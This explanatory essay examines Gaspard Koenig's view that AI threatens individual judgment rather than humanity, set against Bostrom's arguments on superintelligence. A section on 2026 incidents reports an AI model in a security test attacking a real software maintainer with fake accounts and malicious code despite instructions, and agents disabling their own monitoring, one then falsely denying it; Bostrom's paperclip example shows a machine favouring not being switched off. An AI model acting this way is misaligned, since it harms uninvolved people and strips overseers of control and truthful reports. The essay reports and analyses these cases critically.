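# Gaspard Koenig on superintelligence and the loss of individual judgment

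## Who is Gaspard Koenig, and what does he say about AI?

Gaspard Koenig is a French liberal philosopher, essayist and novelist. He worries that artificial intelligence (AI) will erode individual judgment, as people gradually stop deliberating and choosing for themselves because it is comfortable to let a machine do it. He thinks the fear of a malevolent superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person that turns on humanity, is misplaced. SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), the announcement of a talk in Paris, summarizes his view that society should be cautious about AI because it will wear away the capacity for critical judgment, not because it will destroy humanity. Koenig thought this had already begun, with people blindly watching the film or taking the road that an algorithm recommends.

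Koenig is a liberal in the European sense. He defends individual liberty, competition and a limited state, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville. But he doesn't oppose all regulation. In a column on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes his columns in English, he argues for keeping everyone under 16 off social media.

### Career

Koenig was born on 3 December 1982, according to Literary Bibliography's *Gaspard Koenig*. He studied at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective schools, and at Columbia University. He wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was a French minister, then worked at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a classical liberal think tank. By the time of the interview *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), he was also teaching philosophy at Sciences Po in Paris and writing columns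 for several newspapers, including the business daily *Les Echos*.

Koenig then went into politics with a movement called Simple, which the Portobello Bookshop's *Gaspard Koenig* dates to 2021. He meant to stand for president in 2022 but could not collect the 500 endorsements a candidate needs. His novel *Humus* won two literary prizes, the Interallié and the Giono, and he has since written and spoken a good deal about soil.

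### How he made the book

Koenig set out his view of AI in *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), a 2019 book that is as much a travel book as a treatise. Over several months he interviewed 125 researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, professors, legislators and artists, travelling westward from Cambridge and Oxford to Boston, New York, Washington, San Francisco and Los Angeles, then to Shanghai and Beijing, Tel Aviv, Copenhagen and finally Paris. Enjalbert (2019), who reviewed the book for *Philosophie Magazine*, singled out four of them: the mathematician Cédric Villani, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Koenig also visited Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, at his home in Berkeley.

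Koenig says in *Das Ende des Individuums*, the German edition of his book, that getting meetings took luck and persistence. Cold emails along the lines of "Hi Mark! I am a French philosopher" got no reply, and he often arrived in a city with half his diary empty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, turned him down with one line, "Sorry, I can't help you." Koenig opens the book with that line and reads it as a sign of the gulf between the people who write algorithms and the people who live under them. Yudkowsky is an odd example of that gulf, because he has spent much of his career warning the public about what the people who write algorithms are doing. The refusal also meant that Koenig missed a chance to hear the argument for fearing superintelligence from someone who helped develop that argument.

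Koenig is modest about his expertise. He admits that he never even got through the introduction of Russell's textbook, and he borrows Montaigne's word *teinture*, a tincture, for the knowledge he picked up along the way. In *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a reviewer for the French doctors' newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin* still found him a little irritating. The reviewer complained that Koenig calls himself a philosopher and an heir of Tocqueville, when he has written an essay in the French manner and is closer to Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, the journalist who founded *L'Express*. This seems fair as a remark about genre, since the interviews are reportage. They record what some well-placed people thought at the time, but they carry little weight as a survey of expert opinion because Koenig met the ones who would see him.

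The first chapter shows how Koenig works. In Los Angeles he tracked down a replica of the Mechanical Turk, the chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. The original beat strong players across Europe because a human expert was hidden inside the table. John Gaughan, the stage illusionist who spent decades on the replica, told Koenig that AI is also an illusion and belongs to the magician's world, and Koenig adopted this view.

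Koenig argues that superintelligence is an illusion and that AI nonetheless threatens people's freedom. The two claims are compatible because a machine can take over people's choices without thinking, if people go along with what it suggests. The book's proportions reflect this, as only the second of its six chapters, "The Myth of Superintelligence", has superintelligence in its title.

### Harari's prediction, and why it worries a liberal

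The question behind the book came from Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus*. Harari wrote that concrete technologies now threaten liberalism, and that a coming flood of extremely useful devices, tools and structures will leave no room for individual free will. He asked whether democracy, the free market and human rights could survive this flood, and according to Koenig, he concluded that they could not.

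This prediction combines two claims. The first is that science has shown free will does not exist. People have argued about that for a very long time, and courts and parliaments have carried on regardless. The second, newer claim is that AI will turn the theory into everyday practice. In Koenig's scenario, an algorithm knows a woman better than she knows herself and proposes choices more rational than any she could have made. Many connected devices then take over more and more of her judging and give her a comfortable life planned in advance. If she is less and less the author of her own actions, why would she still need a vote, and why should she accept even the slightest criminal responsibility for what she does?

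Koenig is a liberal, and liberals have more to lose than most people when AI makes decisions for individuals. He defends the idea of an autonomous individual who decides freely and is responsible for her acts, and in his account Western societies have more or less rested on this idea since the Enlightenment. Individual rights protect a person's choices, so they protect little once AI makes those choices for her. Defenders of markets say that the customer is always right, and Koenig asks how that can hold when an algorithm has produced the customer's motives. Elections add up voters' preferences, which makes sense only if the preferences are their own. Criminal courts blame people for choosing wrongly, and Koenig notes that the US Supreme Court has treated free will as a condition of the legal system as a whole.

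The threat is hard for liberals to see because nobody is forced to do anything. Liberals usually consider an act free if it isn't coerced, and following a recommendation easily meets that test. Koenig replies that perhaps not every voluntary act is free. He asks, provocatively, what difference remains between Google and the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges for the same ends. (A nudge steers a choice by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them.) The comparison goes too far, since the party can also use the police when a nudge fails. But it conveys Koenig's view that the steering itself is the problem, whoever does it.

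Koenig thinks liberalism can adapt because it has before. After the crash of 1929, liberals gave up the most radical form of laissez-faire and conceded that the state had to regulate. In his view, AI should now make them question the primacy they give to individual rationality. He complains that most of them refuse, worn out by centuries of fighting the enemies of technology and dazzled by progress. He sees a notable exception in Peter Thiel, the investor and declared libertarian, who likes to say that AI is communist because it centralises and standardises.

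Koenig set out to test Harari's conclusion, and his journey ended with a conversation between the two men in Tel Aviv. His own answer concedes part of Harari's argument. Enjalbert explains that Koenig, drawing on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, turns *libre arbitre* (free will) into *arbitre libre*, the capacity to reflect on one's choices and own them even though they have causes. If that capacity is enough for liberty, science can be right about causes without liberalism losing anything essential. That leaves the practical half of Harari's prediction, whether people who rely on AI keep this capacity or give it up. This is largely a question of evidence, which neither philosophical reflection nor Koenig's travels can settle.

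### Superintelligence and existential risk

The best-known statement of the fear that Koenig rejects is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition requires only performance, so a system could meet it without consciousness, a body, feelings or ill will. Bostrom's term "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe can be existential even if everybody survives it.

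The fear is that people will build a superintelligence whose goals differ from theirs. Because it would plan better than they do, it would get its way where the goals conflict, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, gave a milder version when explaining why he signed the pause letter, the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He saw no guarantee against someone soon developing dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals and values. Such systems, he added, could do harm despite their programmers' objectives. A shorter public statement followed that spring. Le Progrès Égyptien's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among those who put the risk of extinction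 from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

In his column on the pause letter, Koenig says its signatories fear a "general" or "hard" AI, meaning one with a form of consciousness that lets it break free of its creators and eventually destroy all life on earth. Bostrom's definition doesn't require consciousness, and adding that requirement makes the fear easier to dismiss. Such loose usage is common. A 2025 essay in the French online journal La Vie des idées calls the whole expectation of superintelligence a mythology and treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. Many researchers use the second term for a system that roughly matches people across most tasks, which is a much lower bar.

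### What he has said since 2019

Koenig has restated his position several times since the book, and the danger that he sets against superintelligence has not stayed quite the same.

Koenig wrote the column for *Les Echos* in the spring of 2023, in response to the pause letter and the Italian data protection authority's ban on ChatGPT. In it, he criticises Bostrom by name, along with Max Tegmark, a physicist who has also written about superintelligence. He calls the fears of Elon Musk and the other signatories exaggerated. The signatories included Harari and Russell, whom he had sought out for the book. Koenig writes that the threat to civilisation lies less in a malevolent AI than in the disintegration of the idea of truth, because nobody can prove, refute or explain what ChatGPT produces.

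Koenig took the same position in an interview with Ivan Napreenko, a Russian sociologist and editor who visited him in his Paris office after the Russian edition of the book came out. ForkLog published the interview, *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, in October 2023. In it, Koenig says the real problem is the circulation of unchecked "knowledge", and he dismisses both "the spectre of a malevolent superintelligence" and the prospect of mass unemployment.

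Koenig has two worries about AI: that people will stop judging for themselves, and that they will be misinformed. The two are connected, since a person who cannot check a claim can hardly weigh it, but either can happen without the other. In 2019 he was mainly concerned with people who let an app decide everything, even if their information is accurate. In 2023, when chatbots were new and prone to invention, he said more about people who decide for themselves but are badly misinformed, although he also told Napreenko how he protects his own free will. He switches off his phone's notifications, and memorises a route before he sets out instead of following directions.

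By November 2024 Koenig's attention had largely moved from AI to ecology. In a talk printed as Koenig (2026), *Nature et liberté en 2050*, he says that after about ten years of promoting classical liberal thought he came to the ecological question, which he now considers the major subject of the age. When discussing AI with Napreenko, he had quoted Tocqueville's hope of provoking a salutary fear that moves people to act. A year later he applies the same passage to the collapse of biodiversity.

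Koenig returned to the subject of AI in February 2025, in the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris, when he updated Microsoft Word and found Copilot, the company's writing assistant, offering to write for him. Worldcrunch published his protest in English. In it he applies his 2019 argument to his own trade. He says people delegate their ability to choose out of laziness or comfort, and "a human who ceases to exercise free will eventually loses it". He calls Copilot an "existential threat", by which he means the end of the modern individual, not extinction. He does not ask for a ban. He calls AI a formidable technology and wants its use to remain a conscious choice, for purposes that people define themselves.

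## Can a machine without a body outthink us, or want anything?

Koenig has two arguments against superintelligence. He says that AI copies the results of thinking without the process, so he calls it an illusion. He also says that a machine has no living body and therefore no goals of its own, so it could not want to hurt anyone. Bostrom's fear requires a machine that is both very capable and pursuing a goal, so either argument, if correct, would be enough to dispel it.

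### Results without the process

Amazon named an online marketplace after the Mechanical Turk. Tens of thousands of freelancers there do tiny jobs, such as sorting pictures, and researchers and companies use the answers to train AI. Koenig heard about these workers from Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist at Microsoft who had studied them for years. They included housewives in India and unemployed Americans, and they earned about two dollars an hour on average. Koenig compares them to the chess player hidden in the table, and he describes AI as the combined and multiplied intelligence of millions of people.

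In the early summer of 2018, the press reported that an AI had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. Koenig thinks this was the wrong headline, because thousands of doctors had labelled the tens of thousands of tumour images the machine learned from. He sees nothing miraculous in ten thousand doctors together doing better than fifteen.

His other example is the cat. Nobody can define a cat precisely enough for a computer. A rule that cats have four paws, for example, fails on a cat that has lost one. So engineers show the machine thousands or millions of pictures that people have sorted into cats and non-cats, and the machine adjusts a huge number of internal weights until it can estimate the probability that a new picture contains a cat. A two-year-old can recognise cats without any such training. Koenig says the human mind can recognise all cats from one, whereas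 AI needs all cats to recognise one. He concludes that the machine reproduces the result of forming a concept without forming one.

This is a fair description of how image recognition worked in 2019, and machines and people do differ in how much data they need. But this supports less than Koenig wants it to. Yann LeCun told him that "neural networks" resemble the brain only as an aeroplane's wings resemble a bird's, and Koenig uses the comparison to warn against confusing the copy with the original. The comparison works at least as well against him, because aeroplanes fly faster than any bird without flapping their wings. In Koenig's own telling, Clément Ader did copy nature, with a bat-shaped machine, and it failed to fly.

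Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, distinguish two projects that have both been called AI since the beginning. One aims at synthetic intelligence, which would be the same in nature as human intelligence but produced by other means. The other aims only at an *ersatz*, a substitute that works in practice. An *ersatz* may fail where human intelligence would not, but it can also surpass it, as at chess and Go. Koenig makes a good case that AI is an *ersatz*, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so an *ersatz* that performed well enough would qualify.

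The point about the ten thousand doctors is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a machine can pool the skill of ten thousand specialists, and then do the same for law, engineering and weapons design, it doesn't become safe because people supplied the skill. The economist Glen Weyl goes further than Koenig in tying AI to people. In Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), an account of one of his talks, Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years, and that separating AI from people is what makes it dangerous. That is sensible advice on how to build AI, but it doesn't settle whether someone will build the separated kind.

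Some machines play well without a hidden human player. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that began with only the rules of Go and played against itself for three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a closed game with a clear winner, which makes this kind of self-teaching unusually easy. Still, the result came out two years before Koenig's book.

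### Common sense and Polanyi's paradox

In one heading of his chapter on the myth of superintelligence, Koenig reverses Descartes's remark that good sense is the most evenly distributed thing in the world, saying that among robots it is the worst distributed. Another heading names Polanyi's paradox, which, like common sense, is an old problem in AI.

Common sense here means knowledge too obvious for anyone to write down. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed testing it with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Readers know that "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so the reader has to know something about putting objects into containers. Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*,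 report that by 2019 several language models scored above 90% on such sentences. The test could no longer distinguish them from people, though it is debatable whether they had common sense or had found the answers another way.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. This was a serious barrier to automation when programmers had to write explicit rules, because they couldn't write rules that nobody could state. Machine learning gets round it by extracting the pattern from examples, as it does with Koenig's cat. Polanyi's paradox still limits automation where good examples are scarce, or where experts recognise good work but can't say what makes it good.

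### What AI could do by late 2026

The hardest recent case for the imitation argument comes from mathematics. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that month, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

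Claude learned its mathematics from human work, and Alpöge steered the approach, so a defender of Koenig could say that there was again a man hidden in the machine, as in the Mechanical Turk. But the man inside the Turk made every move, while *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". There was also no existing proof of the hypothesis for Claude to copy, so whatever process produced this one did not just return a result that people already had.

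There is also good evidence for Koenig's view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results against what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Polanyi's paradox would predict roughly these problems, since an experienced researcher may be unable to say how she knows which of twenty findings matters, whereas a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

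The mathematician Giuseppe Longo would expect this pattern to last. He describes a language model as a probability distribution over existing sequences of characters, and he holds that finding correlations among signs is irreducibly different from how evolution and humans produce something new. His view has been hard to defend for mathematics since November 2026, unless one denies that a new proof of a famous conjecture is something new. It is still a reasonable guess about work where nobody can check the answer mechanically. Epoch AI's results show that the models of 2026 fall well short of superintelligence, which would have to excel in virtually every domain. The results can't show that later models will have the same weaknesses, and Koenig's argument gives no reason why they must.

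### No body, no ends

Koenig makes his argument about motive in a few lines of the 2023 column. Koenig recommends the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio as an antidote to Bostrom and Tegmark, because Damasio brings out the part that the living organism plays in thought. The central idea is homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal state, such as its temperature, within the limits it needs to survive. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

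1. To find meaning in things and make decisions, a being needs ends: some outcomes have to matter to it.
2. Ends come from having a living body that must keep itself going.
3. A superintelligence would have no such body.
4. So it would have no ends, and could "want" neither good nor evil.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which Koenig supports by saying that people can give meaning and decide because they are made of flesh and blood. Having a body may well be how humans came to have goals, but that doesn't show that a body is necessary for having them, just as the fact that birds have feathers doesn't show that flight requires them.

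Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic and colleagues (2024) argue for the embodied view at greater length in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization*. They note that any situation has countless features, and that an organism must work out which of them matter before it can reason about them. They trace this ability to the way living things maintain themselves. Food and danger matter to a bacterium because it can die. An algorithm, by contrast, starts with a problem that someone else has framed. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture the ability, and that agency and cognition are therefore not fundamentally computation.

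This is a better argument than the one in the column because it connects Koenig's two claims. A machine with no stake in anything would have no goals, and for the same reason it would be bad at telling what is important. Epoch AI's finding about key results fits this argument, but it could also be explained by developers having so far trained models mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to score. Models from the next few years should help show which explanation is right, because on the embodied view the weakness should persist however much training improves.

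Andler and Khamassi add that artificial general intelligence requires some autonomy, meaning a capacity to set one's own goals and actions and to order those actions towards the goals. They also point out that AI's founders soon set aside consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's acts, although human cognition is very hard to conceive of without them. Koenig could use this to argue that either a machine has no goals of its own, and isn't generally intelligent, or it has them, and someone must explain where they came from.

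But Andler and Khamassi also say that the increasing combination of AI and robotics has reopened the question of autonomy. The third premise is true of today's machines, but engineers might change that. They could build a robot that stops working unless it keeps its own charge and temperature within limits. If that counted as a body in the relevant sense, the robot would have a reason to protect itself from the moment it was switched on, and Koenig's reassurance would no longer hold.

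Koenig ends this part of the column by accusing Bostrom and Tegmark of dualism. Damasio, he says, has vindicated Spinoza against Descartes, while Bostrom and Tegmark are the "new dualists", metaphysicians who believe in an all-powerful mind. Bostrom's position doesn't require dualism in Descartes's sense, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate substances. He thinks that different physical systems, such as brains and computers, could do the same work, and his superintelligence would seek large amounts of matter and energy. The charge makes more sense as a complaint about method, that Bostrom studies intelligence as if the body made no difference. That would be a serious mistake in studying human intelligence. Bostrom answers that human minds occupy one small corner of the space of possible minds, so facts about them are a poor guide to the rest.

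### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom (2012) published a reply to the argument about motive, *The Superintelligent Will*, eleven years before Koenig's column. One of the two claims it defends, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis doesn't require a machine to have anything like human desires. Bostrom allows for a system so alien that it contains nothing recognisable as a belief or a desire and still steers the world towards some outcome.

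According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because those means help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

One of his examples shows how this could work without any feeling. Suppose that a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips that meet a specification. It scores 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't, and it always picks the action with the highest expected score. It makes the paperclips and estimates a 99% chance that they meet the specification. (The numbers are only for illustration.) If it stops, its expected score is 0.99. An inspection that finds and repairs nine faults out of ten raises the score to 0.999, and a second, equally good inspection raises it to 0.9999. Each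 gain is a tenth of the one before but never reaches zero. As long as inspections don't lower its score in some other way, the machine always has a reason to run another, and to acquire more sensors, computers and energy to do so. If its owner plans to switch it off after the first inspection, the machine compares 0.999 with 0.9999 and favours a plan in which she leaves it on.

The machine compares numbers without ever hating its owner, fearing death or enjoying paperclips. Bostrom is wary of calling such tendencies "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. He remarks that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

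Bostrom can agree with Koenig that a superintelligence need not want good or evil, because his argument never relied on malice. A machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced more digits, then turn on them once it calculated that destroying them would produce more. Koenig's conclusion doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the kind of wanting that a living creature feels. The danger comes from a machine that reliably selects actions leading to some outcome. Such a machine need not be conscious, though his column assumes it must be. The column also calls Bostrom and Tegmark astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios, a label that fits Tegmark better than Bostrom, whose paper gives his address as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

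La Vie des idées makes a complaint close to Koenig's, that intelligence, learning and agency are attributes of persons and become metaphors when people apply them to machines. Bostrom opens his paper with a similar warning, that readers will project human motives onto AI and expect a clever machine to be curious, modest or kind. People already say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think, and artists for old science-fiction magazines drew alien monsters carrying off women, which assumes that the monsters would share the artists' tastes.

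His reply also has limits. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it doesn't make any particular combination of goal and intelligence easy to build. The paperclip machine stops checking as soon as the downsides of another inspection outweigh the tiny gain. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, stresses that Bostrom answers critics by appealing to an AI that *could be* programmed with overwhelming and permanently stable final goals. Developers train today's models rather than programming them in that way, and they have to find out what goals result, if any, by watching what the models do.

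### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) explains that a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended route, which made the task very hard or impossible within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber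 safeguards. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the episode in a simulation. They added up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample they observed, even with all sixteen. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would hurt real people.

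This incident is awkward for Koenig because people gave the model its goal, and it adopted harmful means that seemed to serve that goal, much as Bostrom describes. The maintainer was at risk whether or not the model felt anything. But the incident is not evidence of a machine with purposes of its own. The model was trying to finish an assignment, and nothing in the investigation indicates that it sought power or survival. By Andler and Khamassi's definition, it set its own intermediate steps but not its final goal.

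Mythos 5's behaviour does not fully fit Bostrom's picture either. A machine with one overriding goal might recognise that an attack was harmful and carry it out regardless. Mythos 5 often convinced itself that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged plainly invalid. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If that is right, the problem is that the model has no settled aims, a possibility that neither Koenig nor Bostrom makes central to his account.

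OpenAI's cases from October 2026 are milder, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not rank them among its most severe. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while carrying out a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the chat history as a reason to do this. Another agent, which was moving a program to a new system, removed the monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

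The details suggest that the agent switched off its own monitoring because it stretched routine instructions too far, although the act looks like instrumental convergence, since supervision can get in the way of almost any goal. OpenAI says the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to explain as an over-literal reading of instructions. The company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A model that did so across many unrelated tasks, with no instruction it could have misread, would be much stronger evidence for Bostrom's thesis than either of these incidents.

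## How does AI weaken individual judgment, and what does the evidence show?

Koenig thinks people lose individual judgment through a long series of small concessions that nobody forces on them. He calls this the turnstile principle, which gives the third chapter of his book its title. In Enjalbert's summary, people pass through one turnstile after another, dazed by comfort and efficiency, and end up leaving hiring, court decisions and even the choice of a spouse to AI.

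### The turnstile

A service records what someone watches, buys or clicks on, uses the record to predict what she will accept, and makes that option the easiest to choose. She takes it because it is good enough and searching for something better would take time. Her choice gives the service a little more data, so its next suggestion fits better. She has also had one less occasion to choose for herself, so choosing feels slightly more like work the next time.

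Koenig told Napreenko about a projector he had bought to connect to his computer, so that he could watch whatever films he liked. It worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, and he had to sign in to Gmail to use them. Google's software then identified him and began pushing content at him. He felt "under assault", although he had agreed to each step and could have returned the projector.

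The usual liberal defences offer little protection here. The user consented every time, and she doesn't want to leave, although she has the right to. She could switch to a competing service, but the easiest way for a rival to win her over is to be even more convenient.

One could reply that nothing is wrong as long as AI's suggestions are good. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes the tempting idea that AI could improve people's well-being in a liberal-minded way, and that this would provide whatever is valuable in autonomy. It treats nudging as an earlier version of the same idea. Harari gives an example in its favour. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he has said that AI would have helped him discover his homosexuality earlier and spared him a good deal of torment.

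Koenig appeals to Mill and to a freedom that includes the freedom to be wrong. This is a claim about what is valuable, so no experiment could refute it. But it needs a limit, because people have always left some decisions to doctors, accountants and friends, and few would say they gave up their freedom by doing so.

### Whom does the recommendation serve?

Koenig also argues that the convenient option may not be best for the person who takes it. He asks Napreenko to imagine a ten-rung ladder with five people standing on rung 5. A decision moves four of them up to rung 7 and one down to rung 3. The average rises from 5 to 6.2, so a system that maximises the average would choose this decision even though it leaves one person worse off. Koenig calls this logic utilitarian, after the moral theory that judges actions by the total or average well-being they produce.

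The example leaves out the effect of many such decisions. If a different person falls each time, then after five rounds everyone has gone up four times and down once, ending six rungs higher than at the start (on a taller ladder). A selfish person could reasonably agree to that. It is much harder to defend if the same person keeps falling, or if nobody tells her that the system works this way.

Koenig applies the ladder to navigation apps. He says the route on the screen isn't necessarily the best one for the driver, because it improves traffic overall. In an invented example, ten drivers want to cross a town. The ring road always takes 20 minutes, and the direct road takes two minutes for every car on it. If all ten go direct, each needs 20 minutes. If an app sends five of them round the ring road, the direct road takes only ten minutes and the average falls to 15. But any driver on the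 ring road could have arrived in 12 minutes by ignoring the app, so its advice was better for the group than for her. Unlike the person on rung 3, though, she is no worse off than before.

Real apps probably don't work like this. The companies don't disclose their algorithms, but Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, assume that the apps optimise each driver's route individually, because the companies can neither predict nor enforce whether drivers will follow a route chosen to benefit others. The researchers simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed them. When every driver used an app, cars travelled on up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did. In heavy traffic in Rome, widespread use of Bing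 Maps raised carbon dioxide emissions by 9%, though in Milan several services cut them by about a fifth.

This is almost the reverse of Koenig's ladder. Each driver gets advice designed for her, but the group can suffer because many drivers get similar advice. The result does support another of his complaints, that AI standardises behaviour.

Some engineers would like to build the system Koenig describes. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) explains that drivers will willingly follow the route that is best for them, but that such routes cannot minimise total travel time. One remedy it reviews is "strategically perturbed traffic information", which leads drivers to improve traffic flow while thinking only of themselves. If an app did this without telling them, it would be a clear case of what Koenig fears.

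The example of Koenig's projector suggests a third possibility, that a recommendation mainly serves the company making it. Koenig complains to Napreenko about AI that tries, for commercial reasons, to influence what he watches and reads. A film that keeps him on YouTube may benefit neither him nor society.

*Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, a review from IRDT, a digital-law institute at the University of Trier, calls the book the most stimulating its reviewer has read on the subject. But the reviewer asks whether Koenig's quarrel is really with utilitarianism. Many applications of AI rest on utilitarian thinking, the reviewer grants, but they don't have to. A dictator could use AI for other purposes, and the reviewer hopes a free person could too.

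Koenig can accept most of this, because he considers technology neutral. He uses AI to identify plants from their leaves and doesn't feel that his phone is pushing him towards anything. He also cites David Graeber and David Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything*, which describes how some communities settled down after the first farming tools appeared while others did not. So he could reply that the aim comes from utilitarianism and AI makes it achievable, by working out what would raise the average and then steering each person separately. But in the same interview he agrees with Thiel that AI is "a communist thing", which is hard to reconcile with his view that technology is neutral.

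The Trier objection also applies only to the ladder. A service designed purely to please each customer, without regard for the average, could still leave customers out of practice at choosing.

### *Arbitre libre* and the remedies

Koenig uses *arbitre libre* to try to distinguish ordinary delegation from surrender. The idea is compatibilist, meaning that a choice can be free even though it has causes. It requires a person to understand what influences her and to act on that knowledge with an intention she has thought about. It does not require a decision that nothing had determined, as free will in the most ambitious sense would.

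Enjalbert gives two examples. A driver can prefer a detour to the route an algorithm has optimised, and a reader can draw up the list of books on which a shop bases its suggestions, so that she still receives recommendations but chooses what they are based on. More generally, people should decide in which areas AI may operate and which principles should guide it.

Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, starts from a similar position. He describes autonomy as a continuing process that a person's surroundings can strengthen or weaken, and rejects the idea of a self free from all influence. But he also describes an experiment at Lund University that poses a problem for Koenig's view. Participants chose the face they found most attractive, and the experimenters then handed them a different one. Most failed to notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. If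 people can sincerely endorse a choice that was not theirs, endorsing a choice afterwards is poor evidence that they made it freely. Koenig's version of autonomy partly avoids this problem because it puts deliberation before the choice. For example, he memorises a route before he leaves, so he has to look at the map and choose a way before anything prompts him.

At the political level, Koenig wants people to own their personal data and be able to move it between services. He admits to Napreenko that his proposals would make AI less efficient, and thinks people must decide whether they value efficiency or freedom more. Ownership would give users some control over the first step of the turnstile, when a service learns their behaviour. But people who click "accept" for convenience may sell their data just as readily for a discount. Ownership also wouldn't protect a student who lets a chatbot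 do his homework, because the chatbot needs no data about him to do it.

The personal remedies require the time, money and skill to keep choosing, which Koenig knows are unequally distributed. He thinks there will always be an educated elite, so he does not expect humanity as a whole to lose its wits. But he fears a widening gap between people who study and people manipulated by algorithms from childhood, which is one reason he wants to keep children off social media.

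### Answers without sources

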